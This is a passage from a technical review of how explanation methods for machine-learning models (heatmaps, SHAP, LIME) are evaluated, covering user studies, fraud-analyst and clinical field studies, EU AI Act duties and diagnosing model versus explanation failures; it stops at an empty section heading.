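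The advantage over no explanation is less certain than the paper's summary suggests. It was significant when Shymanski and colleagues measured performance by participants' bonuses (p = 0.036), but not by the error in years (p = 0.073). The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves, based on a pension calculator, so the experiment is better evidence about questionnaires than about feature attributions.

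People sometimes notice a bad explanation. Shymanski and colleagues cite a study by Nourani and colleagues in which participants' confidence differed between meaningful and meaningless heatmaps. But a meaningless heatmap is easier to recognise than an uninformative one that looks sensible. Labarta and colleagues describe an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani, with 41 participants, on a model that used race and gender to make bail decisions. Users were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model when a misleading explanation named acceptable factors instead of race and gender.

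A hospital that tests heatmaps with radiologists should therefore include a baseline group of the kind Mohseni and colleagues discuss, which sees a plausible heatmap unrelated to the classifier, such as the fixed lung-shaped glow. Another group should see only the classifier's output and confidence, because that is the simpler alternative to a heatmap.

### Do machine scores predict results with people?

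Running automated tests before experiments with people saves money only if the methods that pass are more likely to help people. Colin and colleagues checked this for faithfulness scores and found that none predicted which attribution methods would be useful or when. Measures of how complex an attribution map was, or how hard it was to tell what feature it showed, predicted failure better.

Kares and colleagues ran a broader comparison, in which 166 graduates in information or communication technology took part. Each participant saw maps from one of three methods for 12 classes of image, such as ostriches. For each class, they studied three maps, estimated how often the network classified images of that class correctly, and predicted which of six further images it would get right. The comparison also included seven machine scores, which covered faithfulness, robustness, simplicity and overlap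 with the object.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Machine scores on which the method came first | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Guided Backpropagation did best on most machine scores, but Grad-CAM led to the best estimates of accuracy, and satisfaction did not differ significantly among the three methods. Grad-CAM's advantage is small and may come from the display, because its maps lay over a clearly visible photograph while Guided Backpropagation's had no photograph behind them. The study also had no group without maps, so it can't show that any of the methods helped.

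Kares and colleagues then tested, within each method, whether people made better estimates for the classes whose maps scored well. Better deletion scores and greater overlap with the object were each associated with better estimates for two of the three methods. Most other associations were absent or reversed. For Grad-CAM and LIME, people made better estimates when the maps were less robust. XAIHealth uses robustness to decide which methods reach its specialists.

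These associations are weak evidence in either direction. Each is based on only 12 classes, and the analysis allowed for differences between participants but not between classes. If ostriches were hard to judge for some unrelated reason, the scores of their maps would appear to matter.

The study's practical advice is also doubtful. Kares and colleagues suggest that Guided Backpropagation may suit audits, where faithfulness matters most. But two of the four scores on which it did best measure simplicity and overlap with the object, not faithfulness. Its maps had also barely changed when Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's weights with random numbers.

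In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues (2024), a team of psychologists and engineers in Dresden, compared how people and a network responded to the same fragments of photographs. Each fragment showed 5% of the photograph. The fragments came from two explanation methods, Grad-CAM and XRAI, or from other people, who had either drawn around the most relevant area or had their eye movements recorded. Participants saw a label such as "lighthouse" and decided whether the fragment matched it, while the network had to classify the fragment.

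The better explanation method depended on the kind of image. In the harder of two experiments, with 24 participants, people made errors in 7.5% of trials with objects when shown XRAI fragments and 15.0% when shown Grad-CAM fragments. With indoor scenes, the error rate was 16.2% for XRAI and 6.0% for Grad-CAM. The network also did better with XRAI on objects. Its top five guesses included the right class for 50% of the XRAI fragments and 30% of the Grad-CAM fragments.

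Müller and colleagues conclude that people and the network largely agreed about the two methods, but the agreement is limited. The network could not classify any of the indoor scenes from such small fragments. When the researchers enlarged the fragments, it did best on indoor scenes with XRAI, the method people had the most trouble with. On landscapes, the network did better with Grad-CAM, as people did, but at the original size it classified only three of 20 images correctly with Grad-CAM and none with XRAI.

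Surprisingly, the network recognised 80% of the objects from the fragments people had drawn, more than from either explanation of its own behaviour. The drawings contain no information about how the network works, but a test that scores fragments by whether the network can classify them would rank the drawings as the best explanation, because it partly measures how recognisable a fragment is.

Ratings were more informative here than in the pension experiment. When 32 of the participants rated how well each fragment showed its class, the ratings broadly followed the error rates. This is probably because people can see whether a fragment looks like a lighthouse, but not whether a heatmap reflects a network.

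Machine scores predict human results poorly, possibly because the scores don't measure faithfulness, as the evidence on perturbation scores suggests, or because faithfulness matters less to people's performance than the clarity of the display. Comparing more scores with more user studies can't separate these reasons. An experiment could do so by using models with planted shortcuts, where the researcher knows which maps are faithful, and showing one group faithful maps and another group unfaithful maps in the same format.

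Until someone establishes a link between machine-centred test results and usefulness, these tests can justify rejecting a method that is demonstrably unfaithful, but they can't identify the most useful of the rest. They may also save less money than expected. Colin and colleagues put the cost of testing one method on one task with online participants at about $50, which is far less than the cost of retraining networks for ROAR. Studies with radiologists cost much more, so a cheap study with lay participants could help choose between methods, as long as the task doesn't require medical knowledge.

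### Language models as stand-ins for participants

Some researchers hope to avoid the cost of human participants by using language models instead. ALMANACS does this for the prediction task. One language model reads examples of another model's answers, with or without explanations, and then predicts its answers to new questions. On average across topics, no explanation method did better than showing the examples alone. This is a stricter test than collecting opinions because the predictions can be checked against real answers, but it doesn't show what a person could learn from the explanations.

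*XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to rate explanations in the role of a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an ordinary user. The ratings run from 1 to 7 and cover eight qualities, including clarity, faithfulness and actionability (how much the explanation helps the user take the right next step). The system produced more than 17,000 sets of ratings for five explanation methods.

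To check GPT-5.4's ratings, the researchers asked 48 people to rate explanations of one case, a customer who might leave a telephone company. They compared people's average ratings with GPT-5.4's for four explanations on eight qualities, which gives 32 pairs. The rank correlation was 0.693, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

This figure overstates how well the model can choose between explanations. If people and GPT-5.4 both tend to rate clarity high and actionability low, the 32 pairs will correlate even if people and the model disagree about which explanation is clearer. Within single qualities, the correlation ranged from 1.000 for simplicity and transparency to −0.894 for actionability, where the model nearly reversed the human order. Each of these correlations is based on only four explanations, and two random rankings of four items have a 1 in 24 chance of matching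 exactly, so neither the perfect agreement nor the near-reversal is reliable.

GPT-5.4 rated the faithfulness of explanations without access to the trained model. It was given the explanation, the name of the explanation method and the type of model, so it may have rated SHAP highly because of SHAP's good reputation. Its faithfulness ratings had almost no correlation with a deletion score (−0.127). They correlated strongly with measures of robustness, but Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues note that this may simply reflect SHAP's higher values on both. If somebody replaced the SHAP values for one case with invented numbers, the procedure would not reliably detect it.

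Even if the model's ratings agreed with people's, the model could only replace a questionnaire. The pension experiment shows that a questionnaire can fail to show whether an explanation taught people anything, and a model that imitated their answers perfectly would have the same problem. The study did not compare GPT-5.4's four roles with real developers, managers or users, so its finding that ordinary users would rate explanations lowest is an untested prediction.

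Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues recommend using the ratings to screen many explanations and decide which ones to study with people. This is a reasonable way to find confusing wording or an overloaded chart before a user study begins. A hospital could use a language model to improve the text beside its heatmaps, but it would still need to test whether radiologists overrule the classifier when it is wrong.

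## Explanations in real work

Most researchers never test their explanations with the people who will use them, so there is little evidence from real work. Experiments with invented tasks can't replace it, because they can't show what happens when a wrong decision costs money or harms a patient.

### How much testing happens

Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 617 conference papers, most of which proposed new methods. Only 11% included a user study, while 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness.

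These figures describe what the papers claim, not how good the tests were. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 22, which is too few to estimate the error in any single figure. The survey covers machine-learning conferences from 2023 and 2024, although the results table also lists one from 2025. It leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

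The same team surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Fifteen (44.1%) did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Fifteen compared explanations with expert knowledge, which measures plausibility, and only four ran user studies. Eight either did not evaluate faithfulness or assumed it. Even so, 26 of the 34 said explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. People with good experiences may have been more willing to answer. Even if the sample were random, it is so small that the true share who did not know how to check quality could be anywhere from about 30% to 60%.

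Medical research has the same gap. *A review of evaluation approaches for explainable AI with applications in cardiology* (Salih, 2024) found that 43% of the studies examined had not assessed their explanations. Another 37% compared them with results in the literature, 11% asked clinicians, and 11% used proxies or statistical analysis. Agreement with the literature is also a form of plausibility, since an explanation that names a known risk factor would pass whether or not the model uses that factor.

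*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) reports interviews with about twenty data scientists who hoped to use explanations, and with a second group whose organisations already used them. The interviewers asked what kinds of explanation each organisation used and how it decided when to use them. Such interviews can show why people adopt a method, but not whether it improves their decisions.

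### Fraud analysts

Two experiments with professional fraud analysts came closer to measuring decisions at work. The analysts review purchases from an online retailer whose model scores each purchase for fraud risk. Software approves purchases with low scores and rejects those with high scores, and people decide most of the cases in between.

Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *How can I choose an explainer?*, ran their experiment in three stages. In the first, three analysts saw only the details of each purchase. The second stage added the model's score, and the third added an explanation. Each explanation listed the six most important features according to LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, an attribution method for models made of decision trees. Half of the purchases were fraudulent.

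In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with the same analysts and made it more like their job. They kept the real share of fraud, about 15%, and let the analysts refer suspicious purchases to a senior colleague. They increased the number of purchases in each condition from 200 or 300 to 500. They also added two conditions with empty explanations, which listed either random features or irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

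Their main measure was the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions. They valued an honest purchase at four times its price, because customers come back. Blocking an honest purchase loses 0.8 times its price on average, since many customers pay another way. Approving a fraudulent one loses three times its price. Suppose an analyst reviews ten purchases of $100, eight of them honest, and makes one mistake of each kind. The possible revenue is $3,200 and the loss is $380, or 11.9%.

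| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Seconds per case, 2021 | Accuracy, 2022 | Seconds per case, 2022 | Revenue lost, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 | 9.5% |
| Details and score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 | 8.9% |
| With LIME | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 | 11.6% |
| With SHAP | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 | 9.7% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 | 10.0% |
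| With random features | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 | 9.0% |
| With irrelevant features | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 | 9.7% |

In 2022, the score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Adding explanations slowed them down without significantly changing their accuracy or the revenue lost. Yet the analysts felt sure of 27% to 36% of their decisions with real explanations, compared with 24% with the score alone.

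The times for 2022 include 600 seconds that the researchers added for every referral. The analysts referred 5.9% of cases without the score and 2.2% with it, so fewer referrals account for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. Referrals account for only 6 of the 16 seconds that SHAP added.

Accuracy was a poor measure of this work. An analyst who approved every purchase would be correct about 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. With LIME, the analysts had the highest accuracy but lost the most revenue. They caught only 38.7% of the fraud, compared with 49.3% when they saw the score alone. These differences may be due to chance, since each condition contained only about 75 fraudulent purchases.

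Amarasinghe and colleagues describe their conclusions as dramatically different from those of the earlier experiment. The results for the score did differ, since it lowered accuracy in 2021 (p = 0.08) and raised it in 2022. The results for explanations were more similar, and neither experiment found that they significantly improved accuracy over the score alone. The researchers also changed several parts of the design at once, so nobody can tell which change reversed the result for the score.

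The random explanations show why good decisions are not evidence of faithfulness. They had nothing to do with how the model reached its score, yet the analysts lost about as much revenue with them as with SHAP. One reason may be that people ignore explanations they find useless. One analyst said in an interview that it was quicker to stop using explanations that made no sense. The random explanations also came last, when the analysts had had time to learn to do this. There were only three analysts, all the staff available for this work, so the researchers could not test whether other people would respond differently.

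### A children's clinic in Norway

In a clinical project in Trondheim, the developers expected to need SHAP, LIME or Grad-CAM but used none of them. Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues followed the project for 18 months for *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025). The model estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy, a movement disorder, from a three-minute video. Three clinicians tried the model on nine infants and saw each estimate only after deciding on the child's care.

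The developers first asked the clinicians what explanations they wanted, but got no useful answers. They then showed only the estimated risk. For the second infant it was 1%, although the clinicians were slightly worried, and one of them asked to see what the model had seen in the video. Later, the developers watched the clinicians settle a disagreement by replaying ten seconds of video until all three agreed. The developers therefore plotted the estimated risk for every five seconds, so that the clinicians could replay the parts where it was high.

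For the third infant, the total estimate was 8% and the graph rose near the end. The clinicians replayed the last 30 seconds and noticed a clenched fist, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually harmless on its own. The only serious disagreement was over the eighth infant, whose risk the model estimated at 76% and the clinicians considered low. One clinician wondered what she had missed, watched the video again and did another movement assessment, on which the infant did poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of the disorder, but decided to monitor the child more closely.

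Sporsem and colleagues conclude that the clinicians trusted the system because they could compare its output with their own judgement. The graph has an advantage over a heatmap because it shows the model's own output for each piece of video and doesn't need a separate method to estimate importance. But it shows only when the risk was high, not why. The clinicians themselves came up with the clenched fist as the explanation, and the model may have responded to something else in those seconds, such as a movement of the camera. Sporsem and colleagues call this risk an "illusion of understanding", in which clinicians wrongly believe that the model reasons as they do. The developers could test the clinicians' explanation by altering the hand in the video and checking whether the estimate changes.

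The study measured success by the clinicians' trust, which can be misplaced. It doesn't report whether the eighth infant turned out to have cerebral palsy, so it can't show whether the second look helped. About nine in ten children in this screening programme don't have cerebral palsy, so a study of nine infants could hardly measure whether diagnoses improved. Two of the study's four authors had also worked on the project, and one of them may profit from the system. But the other two authors collected and analysed the data.

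### Measuring the effect on live decisions

The fraud experiments used past purchases, and the Norwegian clinicians saw the model's estimates only after making their decisions. Measuring how explanations affect live decisions is harder. *Lessons from Usable ML Deployments and Application to Wind Turbine Monitoring* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a plan for doing so, but reports no results yet. The system combines a model with explanations to help engineers prevent brake pad failures in wind turbines. The researchers planned to compare one to three months of its use with similar periods in the past.

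Zytek and colleagues considered several measures. Total downtime matters most to the company, but many other things affect it. Brake pad failures are more specific, but only about one occurs each month. If failures happen independently, there is a 20% chance of seeing at most one in three months even if the system makes no difference, which could be mistaken for success. They thought the share of alerts that engineers investigate was more promising. It is easy to count, but a persuasive false explanation could raise it as much as a faithful one. Comparing the results with past periods also can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the model, because the engineers receive both at once.

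A hospital could separate the effect of the heatmaps from that of the classifier's output by showing the output for every X-ray and the heatmap for a random half. But it would need many films. Suppose radiologists overrule 70% of wrong outputs without heatmaps and 60% with them. The hospital would need about 350 wrong outputs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the classifier is wrong on 5% of films, that means about 7,000 films per group. Radiologists might also apply what they learn from the heatmaps to the other films, which would make the difference harder to detect.

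Published cases are probably not typical either, because a company whose explanations confused its staff has little reason to write about it. Field studies are better for finding out what people need, as in the Norwegian clinic, than for measuring how much explanations help in general.

### What a deployment check should watch

An explanation method that passed its tests before deployment may behave differently later. XAIHealth calls for monitoring but doesn't specify the details. Monitoring should cover changes in the data and the model, what users do, and how their decisions differ with and without explanations.

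Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, warns that explanations can become outdated or misleading when the data change. One experiment discussed there shows that this may not be visible in the model's predictions. Stępka and Stefanowski (2025), in *Explaining Concept Drift through the Evolution of Group Counterfactuals*, trained a model on artificial data with several clusters, then removed one cluster and retrained the model. They explained the old and new models with group counterfactuals, each of which states one change that would alter the output for a whole group of similar cases. The two models made almost identical predictions, but the counterfactuals for the remaining clusters differed moderately.

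For example, suppose a model calls films healthy if their brightness is below 5 and diseased otherwise, and every film has a brightness of either 2 or 8. A diseased film's brightness would have to fall by more than 3 for the model to call it healthy. If retraining moves the boundary from 5 to 4, every film keeps its label, but the brightness would now have to fall by more than 4.

Stępka and Stefanowski conclude that their model's logic had shifted. This is plausible, but their method favors counterfactuals in regions with plenty of data, so removing a cluster might change the explanation even if the model stayed the same.

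SHAP values can also change while the model stays the same. In the earlier example with the model 2x₁ + x₂, the patient's x₂ was 8 above the average of 1, so its SHAP value was 8. If the average rises to 7 among new patients and the software updates its reference data, the SHAP value of x₂ for the same patient falls to 2.

A hospital can separate some of these causes by generating heatmaps for the same set of X-rays every month, with the same settings and reference data. If the heatmaps change, the cause must be the model or the explanation software. The hospital should first run the software several times on the unchanged model, because some methods give different results each time, which led Stępka and Stefanowski to replace part of their procedure. The hospital also needs to check heatmaps for recent X-rays, since the fixed set can't reveal the effect of a new scanner.

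A new version of the model may make the same predictions as the old one but rely on different features. The hospital should therefore repeat its known-answer tests, including the one with a planted mark, before using the new version. The theorem by Caraker and colleagues implies that a changed heatmap is not necessarily a fault.

The hospital should also record how often radiologists overrule the classifier. If they do so less often, the classifier may have improved, or they may have stopped checking it. To tell which, the hospital must wait for confirmed diagnoses and count how often radiologists overruled right and wrong outputs separately. Complaints help find heatmaps that look wrong, but nobody is likely to complain about one that highlights the lung when the classifier relies on the hospital's mark. Leaving out the heatmap on a small random share of films would let the hospital keep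 comparing results with and without it, and could slowly build up the large sample needed.

There is no standard way to score such changes. Stefanowski points out that existing measures assess explanations at a single point in time. The experiment with group counterfactuals used artificial data with clearly separated clusters. A hospital would have to set its own alarm thresholds, based on how much its explanations normally vary.

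### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires explanations for systems it classes as high-risk. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) sets out three layers of duties. Under Article 11, the provider must document the system's design, logic, performance and interpretability. Articles 13 and 14 require instructions that describe the system's capabilities and limits and help users interpret its output and oversee it. Article 86 applies when a system listed in Annex III, such as one for credit scoring, supports a decision about a person. The organisation using the system must give that person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

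The EU has postponed most of these duties. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* (2026), the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products covered by Annex I. An X-ray classifier sold as a medical device would usually fall under Annex I, so Article 86 would not cover its patients.

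The start date of Article 86 is less clear. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the delay as covering sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in another chapter. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) notes that the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 has not changed, so the right to an explanation may already exist. However, the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk.

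These articles create a duty to explain, but they specify no test of whether an explanation is faithful. Sovrano and colleagues infer from the wording and purpose of each duty which properties an explanation needs, such as faithfulness and robustness. Their reading is reasonable, because a false reason would hardly be a "meaningful" explanation for someone contesting a refused loan. But a bank could send the applicant a clear list of reasons without checking that it reflects the bank's model, and the applicant would have no way to tell.

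Sovrano and colleagues also rated ten common explanation methods from 1 to 5 on seven properties. They used ChatGPT to generate the first ratings, then revised them using the literature. SHAP scored 5 for naming only features that affect the output and 5 for leaving none of them out, while LIME scored 2 on both. SHAP scored 4 for stability and LIME scored 1. The researchers combined the ratings into a score for each article of the Act, but they warn that a high score does not prove compliance.

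The ratings may help a company choose which methods to test, but they can't show whether an explanation of its own model is faithful. SHAP's ratings also seem too high. The top marks apply to exact values, not to the fast approximation that did badly in the experiment by Khakzar and colleagues. SHAP also scored 4 for resistance to manipulation, despite the attack by Slack and colleagues.

The postponement gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how providers can comply. These could require evidence of faithfulness. Until they do, a hospital that wants such evidence should ask for it in its contract with the supplier.

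## Telling a model failure from an explanation failure

Suppose a radiologist complains that a heatmap highlights the corner of an X-ray instead of the lung. The cause could be the model, the explanation method, the display or the radiologist's beliefs, and the complaint may sound the same in all four cases. The hospital has to decide what to repair, and replacing the model won't help if the heatmap software is at fault.

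### Four places to look

The model is at fault if it relies on something it should ignore, such as the hospital's mark on an X-ray. In that case, adding the mark to an X-ray without it raises the pneumonia score. This test doesn't use the heatmap, so a fault in the explanation method, the display or the reader can't cause the increase.

The explanation method is at fault if its numbers misrepresent the model. For example, a heatmap may highlight a mark even though adding or removing the mark does not change the model's score. The tester finds this fault by comparing the heatmap with the model's measured response.

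The display is at fault if the attribution values are right but the picture gives the wrong impression. Some software rescales the colours for each image so that the largest value is always bright red. A film whose largest attribution is 0.02 then looks as alarming as one whose largest attribution is 0.8. If readers change their answers when they see the same values on a fixed colour scale, the original display was misleading them.

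If a reader sees the map correctly but draws the wrong conclusion from it, the fault lies in the reader's beliefs. For example, a radiologist may assume that every highlighted area counts as a sign of disease, which is false for suppressor variables. To separate this from a display fault, the tester can ask readers which area the map highlights and then what they conclude about the model from it. A wrong answer to the first question points to the display.

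Transparent models make failures easier to study because they rule out the explanation method as a cause. Sokol and Vogt cite research in which people found a linear model's formula confusing. That confusion must have come from the display or the readers.

Readers may also ignore the map. *Closing the Trust Gap in Medical Imaging AI* describes a sham aneurysm-detection model that found almost no aneurysms. Radiologists performed no worse with its saliency maps than they did with a high-performance model. We can't tell from their performance alone whether they recognised the bad maps or ignored both sets.

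### A diagnostic procedure

No established standard exists for finding the cause. The steps below combine published tests, most of which earlier sections describe, and nobody has validated them as a sequence.

1. Change the suspected feature directly and watch the model's output. Add the mark to clean films and remove it from marked ones. Make the same changes with random patches of the same size, to see how much the output moves when any patch changes.
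2. Run the explanation method on control models. Train one copy of the classifier to rely on the mark and another to ignore it, and confirm both by step 1. The maps should highlight the mark only for the first copy.
3. Scramble the classifier's weights, confirm that its outputs have changed, and check whether the map changes too.
4. Compare several explanation methods that answer the same question about the model.
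5. Change the display while keeping the numbers fixed. Show some readers a heatmap and others an outline or a list of regions, then ask both groups what the explanation highlights and what it means.

Changing the input directly comes first because it tests the model without relying on any explanation. The test has to both add and remove evidence, because a model with two sources of the same evidence may not react when only one is removed.

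Comparing methods is the weakest step because two methods can agree when they share a flaw. For instance, two methods that use a black image as their baseline will both assign no importance to a black mark, even if the model relies on it.

| Pattern of results | Likely cause | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the mark moves the output, and the map highlights the mark | Model | The mark may help the model cancel noise, like a suppressor |
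| Changing the mark moves the output, but the map highlights only the lung and also misses the mark in the control model that relies on it | Model and explanation method | The method may answer a different question from the one the test asks |
| Changing the mark has no effect, but the map highlights it, as it does for the control model that ignores the mark | Explanation method | The model may hold the mark in reserve as backup evidence |
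| The map stays the same when the weights are random | Explanation method | The films may suit any network, trained or not |
| The map passes the tests, but readers misreport what it highlights until the display changes | Display | The new display may also leave out part of the explanation |
| The map passes, and readers describe it correctly in every format but misjudge the model | Reader's beliefs | The tester may be wrong about the disease |
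| Explanation methods disagree, and nobody has changed the input | Unknown | Any of the four |

### Cases where the model was at fault

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, studied a neural network and an older kind of image classifier, a Fisher vector classifier, which recognised horses about equally well. They explained both with layer-wise relevance propagation. The network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps often highlighted the lower left corner of the image. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset had a photographer's source tag in that corner, which nobody had noticed.

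When the researchers then removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it a horse. These edits confirm the first pattern in the table without relying on the heatmaps.

The neural network also used a shortcut. It needed square images, so the software padded other images by repeating their border pixels. This often gave pictures of aeroplanes plain blue edges, which the network learned to use. Researchers had looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes without noticing. Lapuschkin and colleagues found the pattern only when software grouped similar heatmaps. When they changed the padding, the network's output changed strongly. The explanation method had produced the clue, but people who looked at one map at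 a time had missed it, so the way of presenting the maps was also at fault.

DeGrave and colleagues made the same kind of check on chest X-rays. Their classifiers for COVID-19 lost half of their predictive performance when they moved to data from other hospitals. The saliency maps often highlighted laterality markers, the letters that technicians place on a film to show the patient's left or right side. The researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative film:

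| | Change in log odds of COVID-19 | Random patches with a larger effect in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Positive film given the negative film's marker | −5.63 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Negative film given the positive film's marker | +13.85 | 4 of 1,000 |

Log odds are the logarithm of the odds, so the first swap divided the model's odds of COVID-19 by about 280 and the second multiplied them by about a million. Any edit might disturb a network, so the random patches serve as a comparison. They show that the markers had an unusually large effect, although only for one pair of films. The maps also highlighted the shoulders, which sat higher in the positive films. Moving the shoulders of a negative film to the top corners raised the log odds by 6.57.

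DeGrave and colleagues also considered whether something other than shortcuts could explain the poor results elsewhere. Simpler models lost as much performance, and the original model did too when the researchers counted a film as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease. The loss therefore doesn't seem to come from the network's complexity or from a mismatch in the labels.

These successes don't show how often a highlighted corner means the model is using a shortcut. Researchers are more likely to publish a shortcut they have confirmed than a highlighted mark that turned out to be harmless, and Adebayo and colleagues found that maps can highlight a tag the model ignores.

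### When a heatmap misses the disease

Studies more often find that heatmaps locate disease poorly. Saporta and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared seven saliency methods with a radiologist benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but all seven located disease significantly worse than the radiologists did. Chapagai and colleagues found a similar gap when they checked whether the brightest point of a map fell inside the diseased area.

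A map that misses the diseased area could reflect a model failure, if the classifier relies on something outside that area, or an explanation failure, if the classifier uses the right area and the map misplaces it. Saporta and colleagues report signs of both. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on small or irregularly shaped disease, as one would expect from a method that starts with a coarse grid. But it also located disease better when the model was more confident, which suggests that some bad maps came from films the model handled badly.

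A map can also overlap poorly with a radiologist's outline when neither the model nor the explanation is at fault. A radiologist outlines the whole diseased area, but a classifier may need only part of it. Suppose an opacity covers 100 squares and the classifier uses 25 of them. A perfectly faithful map highlights those 25, and its overlap with the outline, measured as the shared area divided by the combined area, is only 25/100. The classifier may also use legitimate signs of disease outside the outline.

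Localisation scores can't show whether the model or the explanation method failed, because they compare the map with the outlined area and leave out the model's response. A tester can measure that response by replacing the outlined area with healthy-looking tissue. If the model's score falls sharply but the map had highlighted something else, the explanation method is probably at fault. If the model's score hardly changes, the tester should make the same replacement in the area the map highlights. A fall in the score then suggests that the map is right and the model relies on something outside the outline.

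### The XAIHealth pneumonia case

The pneumonia system that Amengual-Alcover and colleagues used to demonstrate XAIHealth passed its machine-centred phase and failed its human-centred one. The classifier was a ResNet18 network with an accuracy of 0.8, and Grad-CAM produced the heatmaps. Amengual-Alcover and colleagues say the classifier was trained on 2,048 X-rays from a hospital in Palma. *To Trust or Not to Trust* (Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same system, gives the total as 2,040, of which only 210 showed pneumonia from COVID-19.

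#### The robustness score

The heatmaps had a mean Local Lipschitz Estimate of 0.082, with a standard deviation of 0.108. The mean passed because Amengual-Alcover and colleagues accept anything up to 0.1 on a scale they take to run from 0 to 1.

The score can exceed 1. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola defined it as a ratio with no upper limit, and it reached 5 and 100 in the earlier examples. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* proves a limit for two methods, but that limit can also exceed 1.

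The result also depends on the units. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, every change in the input is 255 times larger, so the score is 255 times smaller. A score of 0.082 on the 0-to-255 scale would be about 21 on the 0-to-1 scale. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) adds that such scores are hard to compare between explanation methods, because each method's numbers may have a different range. A cut-off of 0.1 means little until somebody fixes the units and finds out what good and bad methods score.

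Some of the heatmaps must have scored above the 0.1 cut-off, even though the mean was 0.082. If every score had been between 0 and 0.1 with that mean, the standard deviation could have been at most √(0.082 × 0.018), or about 0.038, but the reported figure is nearly three times as large.

Amengual-Alcover and colleagues cite a meta-evaluation against faithfulness scores, but the Local Lipschitz Estimate was also among its ten imperfect scores. They accepted the estimate because it passed two further tests from *Meta-evaluating stability measures* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024). The first uses exact explanations of a decision tree, which should get a perfect robustness score, and the second uses random noise as the explanation, which should get a bad one. Two other robustness scores passed the first test but failed the second.

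The first test's assumption is doubtful because a decision tree can switch branches when one pixel crosses a threshold, and an exact explanation must then change too. Neither test checks whether the score is related to faithfulness.

#### The trust score

In the human-centred phase, two radiologists each judged 80 films, 40 of which they had in common. The screen showed the X-ray, the classifier's output and the heatmap, and the radiologists could only agree or disagree with the output and heatmap together. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues counted agreement as trust and compared it with whether the output was right. They used three counts:

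- TT, right outputs that the radiologist trusted;
- UT, right outputs that the radiologist did not trust;
- TF, wrong outputs that the radiologist trusted.

The trust score, called F1, combines the share of right outputs that the radiologist trusted with the share of trusted outputs that were right. It simplifies to

F1 = 2TT / (2TT + UT + TF).

A radiologist who trusts every correct output and no incorrect ones scores 1. The first radiologist had TT = 7, UT = 57 and TF = 14, for a score of 14/85, or 0.165. The second scored 0.026, so the mean was 0.095. Amengual-Alcover and colleagues concluded that the users did not trust the system and returned it to phase 0.

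A high score would not have shown appropriate reliance either. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues calculate that a user who trusted every prediction would score 0.97 with a model that is right in 757 of 809 cases.

The published version of the trust study, *Toward a novel measure of user trust in XAI systems* (2026), gives different counts for the wrong outputs:

| | First radiologist, 2024 | First radiologist, 2026 | Second radiologist, 2024 | Second radiologist, 2026 |
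|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right outputs trusted | 7 of 64 | 7 of 64 | 1 of 64 | 1 of 64 |
| Wrong outputs trusted | 14 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 13 of 14 | 1 of 16 |
| F1 calculated from these counts | 0.165 | 0.192 | 0.026 | 0.030 |

In the 2024 counts, the first radiologist accepted most wrong outputs and rejected most right ones, so something on the screen may have been seriously misleading. In the 2026 counts, the same radiologist rejected almost every output, right or wrong. The two patterns need different repairs, but the trust score is nearly the same for both.

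The 2026 counts are probably correct, because they match a separate table of the 40 shared films, in which the first radiologist trusted six outputs and the second trusted none. But the same paper still lists 21 trusted outputs for the first radiologist across all films, which fits only the older counts.

#### What failed?

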